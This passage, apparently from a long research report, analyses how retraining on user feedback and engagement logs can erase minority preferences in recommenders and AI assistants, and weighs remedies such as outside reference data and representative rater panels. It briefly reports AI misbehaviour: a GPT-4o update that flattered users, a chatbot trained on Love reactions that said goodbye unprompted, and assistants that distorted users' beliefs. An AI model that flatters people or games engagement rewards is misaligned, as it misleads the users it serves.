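Z1 and Z2 are the averages of e^r1 and e^r2 over the old model's outputs. Suppose the first group is a 20% minority that prefers detailed answers. If detailed answers become rare, Z1 falls, and each remaining detailed answer gets a larger boost. Someone who looks through a long list of candidates can still find the one detailed answer on it, so the minority keeps picking detailed answers even when the model seldom writes them.

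The balance is exact only if neither group is ever drawn to the other's favourites. The paper calls such attraction leakage. κ1 measures how strongly the first group's reward favours the second group's outputs, relative to its own, and κ2 measures the reverse. At κ1 = 0.1, a member of the first group who chooses between one favourite of each group picks the other group's about one time in eleven. If the loop settles with both groups' favourites still present, the first group's share lies between

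(q − κ1)/(1 − κ1) and q/(1 − κ2)

For a 20% minority with both κ values at 0.1, the limits are 11% and 22%. If there are only two kinds of output and both groups have the same κ, the formula for a round also gives the exact result:

| κ | How often people pick their own group's favourite | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final share of a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 19% | 20% | 19% |
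| 0.05 | 95% | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 11% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

The lower guarantee no longer holds once κ1 reaches q. In the last row, the minority's answer disappears even though its supporters choose it four times out of five.

The limits also show that the loop favors the group less willing to accept the other's answers. A 20% minority reaches the upper limit of 22% if its members never accept the majority's answers while the majority sometimes accepts theirs. If only the minority is flexible, it ends at 11%. A proportional system would give the minority the same share in both cases, because its size is the same.

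The proportions depend on q, which is set from outside the loop and stays the same in every round, whatever users do. It can represent a group's real size or a policy decision about its influence. The loop needs no fresh human text, but someone has to know that the minority is 20% of the population and keep giving it 20% of the picks. If developers instead estimated q from the users still giving feedback, it would fall whenever dissatisfied minority users left.

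### How many outputs users choose from

The limits also assume that each user chooses from very many outputs, but assistants that ask for comparisons usually show two. The next table gives the final share of a 20% minority with no leakage, meaning that everyone picks their own group's favourite whenever it is offered.

| Outputs to choose from | Final share of the minority's answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
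| 4 | 0% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 20% |

When an answer is rare, the chance that a user sees it among K outputs is roughly K times its share of the model's answers. If a group makes a fraction q of the picks, its favourite answer can recover only if q · K is greater than 1. With four outputs, the group needs more than 25% of the picks to keep its favourite in the model. With two, it needs more than half, so no minority can do it. A small K slows the majority's takeover when there is one shared reward, but it removes the minority's protection when there are two separate groups.

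Developers could avoid this by choosing what goes into each comparison. If every pair contains one short and one detailed answer, the picks split 80/20 however rare detailed answers have become, and a model that imitates the picks returns to 20% detailed answers in one round. The picks are then more like a survey, because the comparisons no longer depend on the model's own shares.

The theory also assumes that outputs outside both groups' favourites fade away, but compromises can survive. Suppose 20% of people prefer detailed answers, 80% prefer short ones, and both groups give medium answers 60% of the weight they give their favourites. With many outputs to choose from, the loop ends with half short answers and half medium ones. The minority may not mind, since getting medium answers half the time suits it better on average than getting detailed ones 20% of the time. But with no detailed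 answers left, the model's outputs no longer show that anyone prefers them.

### What happened when the weights were uneven

The experiments in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* support the theory much better for equal groups than for minorities. In one, an image model went through 25 rounds on CIFAR-10 with two groups, each preferring a different class of picture. The table compares the entropy of the classes in the final pictures with the entropy of an exact split between the two preferred classes. Entropy is zero when every picture belongs to the same class.

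| Weight of the smaller group (q) | Measured entropy | Entropy of an exact split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

At 40% and 50%, some pictures from other classes also remained, so the entropy is higher than an exact split would give. At 30% and below, nearly all the pictures belonged to one class. An entropy of 0.04 means this class had more than 99% of the pictures, although the smaller group had made 30% of the picks.

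The paper describes this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference, but its formulas predict a share close to q when leakage is low. The gap may arise because the theory assumes each new model reproduces the picks exactly, while the real model learned from only 2,500 pictures per round. In a simulation that applied the formula directly, a group with a weight of 10% ended with 9.0–9.5%.

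In the language experiments, GPT-2 kept a wider range of lengths when its two simulated groups wanted very different lengths. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model, went through 30 rounds with rewards for helpfulness and safety. About 60% of its word pairs stayed distinct with both rewards, compared with 47–49% with either alone. Using two rewards preserved variety, but the experiments weighted them equally, so the results can't show whether a 20% minority would keep 20% of an assistant's answers.

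Another image experiment used three automatic scorers of picture quality. Pictures stayed varied by a given scorer's standard mainly when that scorer was among those used to select them. Including other tastes in the weights therefore does little to protect a taste that is left out.

### A stable signal under strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about loops in which the system has a large influence on its users. In Hardt's main example, the time people spend on a video has two components. One is a stable signal s, such as the quality of the video, which doesn't depend on the model. The other is the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength b, because the service displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The next model learns the sum:

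new prediction = s + b · old prediction

Suppose romance films have a signal of 70 minutes and a feedback of 0.5. Starting from zero, the predictions are 70, 105 and 122.5, and they approach 70/(1 − 0.5), or 140. If b were 1 or more, they would grow forever. Hardt shows that regularisation, here a penalty on large predictions, prevents this. With a penalty weight c, the predictions settle at

s / (1 + c − b)

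as long as b is positive and less than 1 + c. The model's influence can therefore be many times stronger than the signal. Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item, and concludes that retraining still settles on quality.

If the feedback is equally strong for every film, all predictions grow by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. Hardt also covers unequal feedback, which changes the proportions. If romance has a signal of 70 and a feedback of 0.5, and action has a signal of 30 and a feedback of 0.2, the predictions settle at 140 and 37.5, so a 70/30 signal becomes about 79/21. This could happen if the service gives its most popular genre the best places on the page. Swapping the two feedback strengths gives 59/41. A penalty weight of 1 would reduce the first distortion from 79/21 to 74/26.

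Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute amounts. Even the ranking depends on the feedback being similar for each alternative. With feedback of 0.2 for romance and 0.7 for action, the predictions settle at 87.5 for romance and 100 for action, so action overtakes romance.

When an assistant chooses between kinds of answer, even equal feedback can distort their shares. Hardt's version for such choices applies the same formula to the logarithm of the odds. Without a penalty, the final odds are the original odds raised to the power 1/(1 − b), where b is the feedback. The ranking stays the same, but a 70/30 preference becomes 84/16 at a feedback of 0.5 and more than 99.9% to less than 0.1% at 0.9.

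Hardt also describes a way to recover the signal from the system's own history. In the film example, the predictions for romance rise by 35 and then by 17.5, so the feedback is 17.5/35, or 0.5. The signal is then 105 − 0.5 · 70, which is 70. The predictions for action are 30, 36 and 37.2, which give a feedback of 0.2 and a signal of 30. Three successive versions are enough to recover the 70/30 split without any outside data. But Hardt notes that if the signal or the feedback changes between versions, the method stops working without further assumptions. Real tastes and page designs change often, so the method is probably more useful as a check than as a replacement for measurement.

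### Fresh data and old data

In Hardt's separate analysis of language models, each training set combines fresh human text with random samples from the latest model, and the new model learns this mixture exactly. Training on it then multiplies the error in any share by the fraction of the data that came from the latest model. With 10% fresh data, the error falls to 90% of its previous size each round.

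Suppose 30% of people prefer a plain style, but an earlier mistake has cut it to 10% of the model's outputs. After seven rounds, the share rises to about 20%, and after 22 it reaches 28%. The fraction of fresh data can decline over time, provided it doesn't decline too quickly.

Recovery is much slower if developers keep all the old data, because the pool grows every round and each fresh batch makes up a smaller part of it. If every addition is 10% fresh and 90% generated, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many rounds. The error left after ten rounds would not halve until about round 10,000.

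Old data protect rare tastes from chance losses, but they also preserve old mistakes. Keeping the first pool helps if its proportions were right. If a model has since filled the pool with lopsided outputs, developers would do better to keep only the human part.

In this model, the share recovers fully only if the samples are unselected. If users pick their favourites first, the share settles below its target, as in the table of floors. If the training method adds a small error each round, some error also remains, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

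### When tastes move with the model

A target from outside the loop is harder to define if the system changes what people like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which users' preferences move a little towards the model's average output after every round. In experiments on CIFAR-10 without reference data, planes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred planes, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set came from the original, evenly balanced pictures, the shares stayed close to even in both cases.

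Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data from outside the loop, every starting point leads to the same final shares. Their proof requires reference data to make up more than 99.7% of the training set, even for users who choose far less sharply than those in the experiments. But the experiments were stable at 90%, and Wei and colleagues point out that their constants describe the worst case. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding how much reference data to use.

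The same study looked for the cheapest way to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each when users initially preferred planes. Pictures of these four classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as pictures of planes.

| Fresh data | Fraction of the training set | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
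| Evenly balanced | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Designed to protect the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

With half of the data fresh and balanced, all four classes missed the target. The designed mix met it at two thirds of the cost of the 80% option. The mix is worked out backward from the floor. If a third of the training set is fresh, a class needs about 24% of the fresh data to guarantee 8% in the model. Four such classes take up about 97% of the fresh data, which leaves almost nothing for the other six. Oversampling can protect a minority taste cheaply, but only if developers have identified it in advance. Each row comes from a single run.

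If the system changes people's tastes, a new survey will measure the changed tastes. A random sample removes the system's influence on who answers, but not its influence on what they like. Comparing regular users with people who don't use the system could give some idea of that second influence, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Calibrating to a target measured afresh

A calibrated recommender should therefore match its lists to a target that developers periodically re-measure outside the loop, rather than to the latest log. Suppose again that a taste starts at 30% and that each round's list falls short of its target by one twentieth. The target is now a weighted average of an outside measurement, which stays at 30%, and the taste's share of the previous list, which users follow.

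| Weight on the outside measurement | Share on the list after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 27.1% |
| 10% | 19.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

When the target comes from outside the loop, the same shortfall occurs each time but never accumulates. A weight of only 10% keeps the taste from disappearing, although the taste still loses a third of its share. This result comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

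The target needs to be re-measured because people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. A list that still matched what someone watched five years ago would be stable, but it would often misrepresent their current interests.

Surveys have sampling error too. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a taste with a 30% share and 0.5 points for one with a 3% share, which is nearly a fifth of that share. These errors are independent from one survey to the next, so they tend to cancel out over time, unlike the losses in a log.

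For assistants, a comparable source is a panel of raters who represent the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies. They used a lottery to select 145 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that records raters' backgrounds. The panel matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. One version of the method trains only on this panel's preferences. The other keeps every rater but gives more weight to those the lottery would be more likely to select. In both versions, raters don't gain influence by making more comparisons, whereas in an ordinary log the heaviest users have the most influence.

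Sana and colleagues judged the trained Llama models against 75 principles that a separate representative panel in the United States wrote. Training on the selected panel came first under all six ways of combining the rankings, and the weighted version beat training that weighted all raters equally. The selected panel was representative only in its members' characteristics, since some of them lived in other countries.

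A representative panel doesn't guarantee proportional answers. Sana and colleagues trained with DPO, which exaggerates majorities even when the panel is representative. To keep the minority's share, developers need both a representative source of preferences and a training method that preserves proportions.

### What random exploration costs

A recommender can collect outside evidence without a survey by showing some items at random and recording how people react. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) explains that such datasets are extremely small because random exposure is expensive and can severely damage a platform's revenue.

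Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, tested a more selective kind of exploration on Facebook Watch, a video service. For four weeks, about 6% of the videos some users saw came from creators who were new to them. The team used separate groups of users to measure the downside of showing these videos separately from the benefit of training on the reactions.

| Comparison with the ordinary system | Change in engagement |
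|---|---|
| Showing the new creators, without training on the results | −0.53% |
| Training on the results, without showing users any exploration | +0.28% |
| Both | No significant change |

With both, the number of strong connections between users and creators rose by 3.5%, and views were spread more evenly over topics. The loss was small, and the better training data recovered part of it. But spreading views evenly doesn't make them proportional. The system also didn't explore at random. It chose creators who shared an audience with what a user already watched, then favoured those who got a good response, so the resulting data still depend partly on the loop.

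Purely random exploration seems to be harder to justify commercially. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a test at the shopping service Taobao in which randomly chosen unfamiliar items brought no significant benefit, and engagement appeared to fall by 0.17%. Taobao got better results by bringing back items that its model had scored highly but never shown, so the model's scores again determined the choice. Spotify's team likewise replaced evenly drawn mixes with ones close to each user's history. In all three cases, exploration was easier to justify commercially when it followed existing predictions more closely, but this also made it less independent of them.

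Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or negative effects on engagement because they miss the long-term benefits. In live experiments on a video platform with billions of users, Su, Liu and colleagues measured how exploration enlarges the range of content the system can recommend and linked this growth to users' later experience.

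Even truly random data would correct errors slowly in small amounts. If such data made up 6% of each training set and the rest were unselected samples from the model, Hardt's formula implies that an error would halve in about 11 rounds. At 1.5%, halving would take 46 rounds, which is almost four years with monthly retraining but less than ten days with five-hour rounds.

Small amounts of random data are also much more useful for estimating a population's tastes than one person's. A million users who each see a few random items can be enough to estimate well how many people like documentaries. But at a rate of 6%, someone who sees 200 recommendations a month would get only twelve random ones. Even if all twelve led to a usable response, the estimate of a 30% interest would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. It may be more practical to ask people about their lesser interests.

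## Does engagement data record taste, exposure or who stayed?

Surveys and random exploration cost money, while engagement data accumulate whenever people use a service. But clicks and ratings can misrepresent people's tastes in three ways, even if every rating is honest. People can choose only from what the system showed them, heavy users leave more records than light ones, and people who quit the service stop leaving records.

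Together, these effects can nearly hide a large minority. Suppose 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users prefer detailed answers and the rest prefer short ones. The company sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better.

1. A third of the 300 have left because they mostly got short answers. Of the 900 remaining users, 200 prefer detailed answers, or 22%.
2. Each of those 200 makes one comparison a month, while each of the other 700 makes two. The 200 therefore supply only 12.5% of the 1,600 comparisons.
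3. In half of their comparisons, both answers are short. They can pick a detailed answer only 100 times, so detailed answers win about 6% of all comparisons.

A model that matched this log perfectly would give detailed answers 6% of the time, about a fifth as often as the original users wanted.

### Which errors a log can correct

Unequal activity is the easiest problem to correct because the log shows who made each choice. If developers give every person the same total weight, the 200 users count for 22% again. This helps less when a group is underrepresented because it has few members than when its members are less active. In the film data that Mansoury and colleagues used, women's recorded tastes drifted towards the average, but equal weights would raise women's share of the data only from about 25% to 28%.

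Developers can partly correct for exposure by dividing the number of times someone chose a type of item by the number of times they were shown it. Suppose a service shows someone 90 romance films and 10 action films, and the person plays 63 of the romances and 3 of the action films. Action makes up 4.5% of the plays. But the person played 70% of the romances they were shown and 30% of the action films, which suggests a 70/30 split of interests. This estimate is fragile because it rests on ten action films. If the person had played one action film instead of three, the estimated action share would be 12.5%, and if they had played five, it would be 42%. If the service had shown no action films, developers could not use this method to estimate the person's interest in them.

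The effect of users leaving is the hardest to correct in engagement data. Developers can keep the records of people who left, but someone who left after two bad answers has hardly any.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat departure as part of the feedback loop. In their model, the size of each group changes every round:

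users next round = current users · ν(loss) + new users

The loss measures how badly the system serves an average member of the group, and the retention function ν converts it into the fraction of members who stay. Standard training minimises the average loss over current users, so it can serve a large group slightly better and a small group much worse. More of the small group then leaves, and the group has even less weight in training the next model.

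Suppose that 95% of users stay after a round in which they get the style they want, and 75% stay if they don't. The assistant starts with 700 users who prefer short answers and 300 who prefer detailed ones. Each round, 70 new users join the first group and 30 join the second. If the assistant gives only short answers, 225 of the 300 users in the minority stay and 30 join, for a total of 255. The majority grows to 735, so the minority's share falls from 30% to 26% in one round. The table shows how the minority's share changes under this policy and four others.

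| How the assistant chooses a style | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run | Total users, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 26% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 1,520 |
| In proportion to current users | 28% | 23% | 18% | 12.5% | 1,067 |
| Detailed 30% of the time, whoever stays | 28% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 794 |
| Each style half the time | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 667 |
| Each user's own preference | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2,000 |

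The second policy is exactly proportional in every round, yet the minority ends with less than half of its original share. Proportional sampling satisfies each group at a rate equal to its share of users, so 89% of the majority stay after the first round but only 81% of the minority. The next model then matches a population with a smaller share of minority users.

Fixing the target at 30%, like fixing the weight q in the two-group loop, preserves the minority's share of the answers but not its share of the users. In new surveys, the minority would eventually make up 20% of users but still 30% of the wider population that new users come from, so the company has to choose which share to match.

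Among the policies that ignore individual preferences, the one that always gives short answers ends with the most users, as the last column shows. A company that tracked only total users would therefore prefer it and might not notice the problem. Personalisation avoids this conflict here only because the example assumes that the assistant knows every user's preference.

### A remedy that aims at equal quality

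Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the current mix. In practice, it ignores examples with a loss below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16. Badly served users then dominate training, whichever group they belong to. Developers don't need to know anyone's group, but they have to assume a minimum size for the smallest group.

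When users leave, their departure can create a minority as well as shrink an existing one. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each, and a single classifier could serve both well. Under standard training, chance differences between the groups grew, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. In an example run, that group had almost disappeared from the data by round 500. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%.

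In the example with 300 and 700 users, the remedy chooses the policy that is best for the worst-served group, which is to give each style half the time. The smaller group stays at 30% of users, so its preferred style gets more than a proportional share of the answers. Unless the assistant can tell users apart, it can't both match its answers to the two groups' shares and keep those shares stable.

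Robust training also treats a high loss as a sign of neglect, although the loss may have other causes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that bad data from attackers can look just like data from a minority group.

They also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the system's help, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using it. The team used 1,000 of these responses to simulate later rounds. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

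Raising retention from 70% to 85% doubles the size at which a group settles, because with steady arrivals that size is the number of new users per round divided by the fraction who leave. But the experiment measured what workers said they would do after one session, and it assigned each a dialect regardless of how they normally write. Nobody actually left the service, so the results for later rounds depend on the model's assumptions.

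### Which part of a history to match

An accurate log can still be out of date. *Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin, Mansoury and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader who read spy thrillers for seven years, then historical novels, then science fiction.

Lin and colleagues looked for the part of a person's history that gives the best-calibrated recommendations. They trained a recommender on everyone's most recent activity, measured its miscalibration, then added the next most recent period and repeated the process.

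| Data | Users | Period covered | Best window for calibration | Best window for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 1,411 | 63 days | Last 5 days | Last 5 days |
| GoodReads (books) | 865 | 8 years | Last 3.5 years | Accuracy rose with longer histories |

The choice of window mattered more for videos than for books. Lin and colleagues plot the improvement without stating its size. They also changed the recommender's training data and left a comparison with re-ranking methods to future work. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about which target Steck's method should use.

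A short window also makes the target depend more on the feedback loop. Suppose documentaries normally make up 10% of someone's viewing, and a fault in the recommender cuts them to 2% for five days. A target based on all 63 days falls only to 9.4%, while a target based on the last five days falls to 2%, so a list calibrated to it reproduces the fault. The current system has influenced recent behaviour more than the rest of the record, even though recent behaviour may be the best guide to current taste.

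On GoodReads, whatever the window, the recommender was better calibrated for people who read a lot and people who concentrated on a few genres than for light readers and people with many lesser interests. Lin and colleagues suggest that the better-served readers have more stable tastes. Heavy readers also supply more data, which could explain part of their advantage. On KuaiRec, the differences between groups of users were not significant.

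### What companies train assistants on

User ratings are only one of the signals OpenAI trains on. The company also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help teach models how to apply the spec's principles.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that a new signal from users' ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, most offline tests looked good and the small number of users in a live test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days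 after releasing it. If an average rating did not reveal a problem this large, it could also fail to reveal a small group's dissatisfaction.

Meta has tested a more direct use of reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart (a Love reaction). They cite recommender systems as their inspiration. They then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

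| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and when users did not want to leave. The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, at roughly 280 more hearts per million responses, because only about 0.1% of responses received a heart before.

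Those hearts came disproportionately from a few uses, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The imbalance here is between tasks rather than people. If companionship made up 10% of messages and received hearts at nine times the rate of everything else, it would account for half of all hearts. Someone who uses the assistant for tax questions would then have little influence on its tone. In the live test, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

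Meta's social chatbots come closer to a full feedback loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, the team selected conversations from real traffic, had trained annotators compare responses, and used the results to train the next version. The stated aim was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released to the public did so in week-long tests.

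Nie and colleagues use annotators' preferences as the main reward because users' reactions are noisy even after filtering. They tried several signals from users but kept only two to help select training examples: whether the user gave a thumbs-up and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes.

The team also caps each character at 3% of the selected conversations and controls the mix of languages and regions, to limit how far popular uses dominate the data. The cap reduces the influence of the most popular characters, but it can't restore conversations with people who have left. Matching the language mix to current traffic would reproduce their absence. A week-long test may also be too short to detect people leaving.

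### What a reaction reveals

Few users press a feedback button, but many react in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations with language models, LMSYS and WildChat. It counted praise, complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, though praise was rare.

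Finding this feedback in a small sample is easier than using it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically, but it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback. The requests that led to praise tended to be slightly more toxic, partly because some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Training on the content of complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

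A positive rating may also reflect how someone feels before they know the consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They flagged those in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Flagged interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values.

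The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the comparison doesn't show that users preferred the flagged behaviour itself. It does suggest that a thumbs-up is a poor measure of what people want on reflection. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with a standard preference model didn't substantially change the rate of such behaviour, so the model was more neutral than the raw ratings would suggest.

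The group of people who leave ratings can change too. The flagged share of rated interactions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify a single cause. They raise the possibility that better models attract fewer complaints about basic errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged, and an improved model eliminates 400 unrelated complaints, leaving 600 ratings. The same 50 conversations now make up 8.3% of the ratings instead of 5%. A minority taste could appear to grow or shrink in the same way.

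### Learning from polite or uninformed users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models over many rounds of training on feedback. The models worked on tasks by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a separate judge accepted as successes. One task was shopping for simulated users in a simulated online store. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

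Another judge was given only the users' reactions and misclassified polite farewells as approval. Three of the five models trained with it fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, when each had trained on one to three failures for which the user had thanked it. An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They had received only about two lessons a day because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp leaves open whether this scarcity caused the decline.

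If one group of users expresses dissatisfaction more politely than another, a judge like the first one would learn incorrectly from the more polite group more often. Kongsilp didn't test this, but a group could lose influence this way while remaining just as active.

In a second task, the models handled customer service for simulated customers who couldn't see whether the model had changed a booking or an order. The improved judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. This problem is worse for assistants than for film recommenders, because a viewer knows whether they enjoyed a film, while someone who asks an assistant to cancel a flight may thank it before finding out that the booking still exists.

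Even when the judge had the true outcomes, the attempts it accepted as lessons were unbalanced. About three quarters concerned airlines, although retail had more than twice as many training tasks, because the small models succeeded more often on airline tasks. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks. It fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telecom, which it never practised. With only three runs, the retail change could be noise, but the imbalance in the lessons is clear. An assistant that learns only from its successes could similarly neglect a minority's preferred style if it starts out bad at that style.

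These experiments used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated. Larger models may judge reactions better, but they couldn't recover information that the users never had.

### Where the comparison with recommenders weakens

The exposure problem is weaker for assistants because someone who wants a more detailed answer can ask for one. People can also search a film service, but an assistant can produce something that wasn't in any catalogue. If the 200 remaining users in the opening example asked for more detail in half of the cases where both answers were short, and developers counted each request as a vote for detail, the recorded share of detailed answers would rise from about 6% to 9%.

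Requests can also help the individual without going through a shared reward model. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's internal state changed between its first answer and its answer after follow-up requests, averaged these changes over a user's conversations, and applied the average to new questions. With 40 simulated users, the best setting on one model raised its Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, from 1,364 to 1,605, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unadjusted model. Because the method keeps each user's feedback separate, the majority's preferences can't override an individual's.

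But asking takes effort, and some users with a minority taste will leave instead. Training on engagement can also give users fewer opportunities to ask. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, responses from both versions trained on Love reactions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

Paid raters weaken the comparison more, because they don't stop rating when the assistant serves them badly. Suppose 30% of raters prefer detailed answers, but the share in the engagement log is only 6%. The combined share is about 25% if developers give the raters 80% of the weight, and 18% if they weight both sources equally. The raters' contribution stays the same even if every user who likes detailed answers leaves.

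This protection depends on who the raters are and what they see. Han and colleagues object that expert annotators follow guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Even a representative panel can't fully make up for users leaving if it rates conversations from current traffic, as some of Meta's annotators do. If people who want help with condolence letters leave, raters will see fewer such letters, and the next model will learn less about them.

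A written specification is another reference point that doesn't depend on which users stay. It can protect a minority taste that its writers thought of, for example with an instruction to adapt the level of detail to the request. But it doesn't measure how many people hold each preference, so it can't by itself keep an assistant's answers proportional to those numbers.

Assistant responses have no agreed genres, which makes drift harder to see but doesn't prevent it. A film service can count documentaries, but an assistant's developers first have to decide which kinds of response to track. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no dedicated pre-release test for sycophancy.

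Even with suitable categories, classification errors can hide part of a change. Suppose the true share of detailed answers falls from 30% to 20%, and an automatic classifier mislabels one in ten detailed answers and one in ten of the others. The measured share falls from 34% to 26%, so a drop of ten percentage points looks like eight. Developers could still detect the drop by asking every version the same questions and using the same classifier.

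Ordinary engagement figures, such as those Nie and colleagues tracked across versions, would not reveal such a change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked group preferences more directly, though across stages of training rather than public releases. They trained three open models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

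When the models answered directly, every training method exaggerated the larger group's lead on questions that the training data covered. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect. The team then tried to undo an existing lean by training the model again. Imitating answers split evenly between the groups brought it close to equal agreement with both. Direct preference optimisation on equally balanced data left it close to its original lean, and a model with an extreme lean needed data with a clear majority for the other side. A company that wins back the users it lost and collects balanced feedback might therefore still have an assistant that favours those who stayed.
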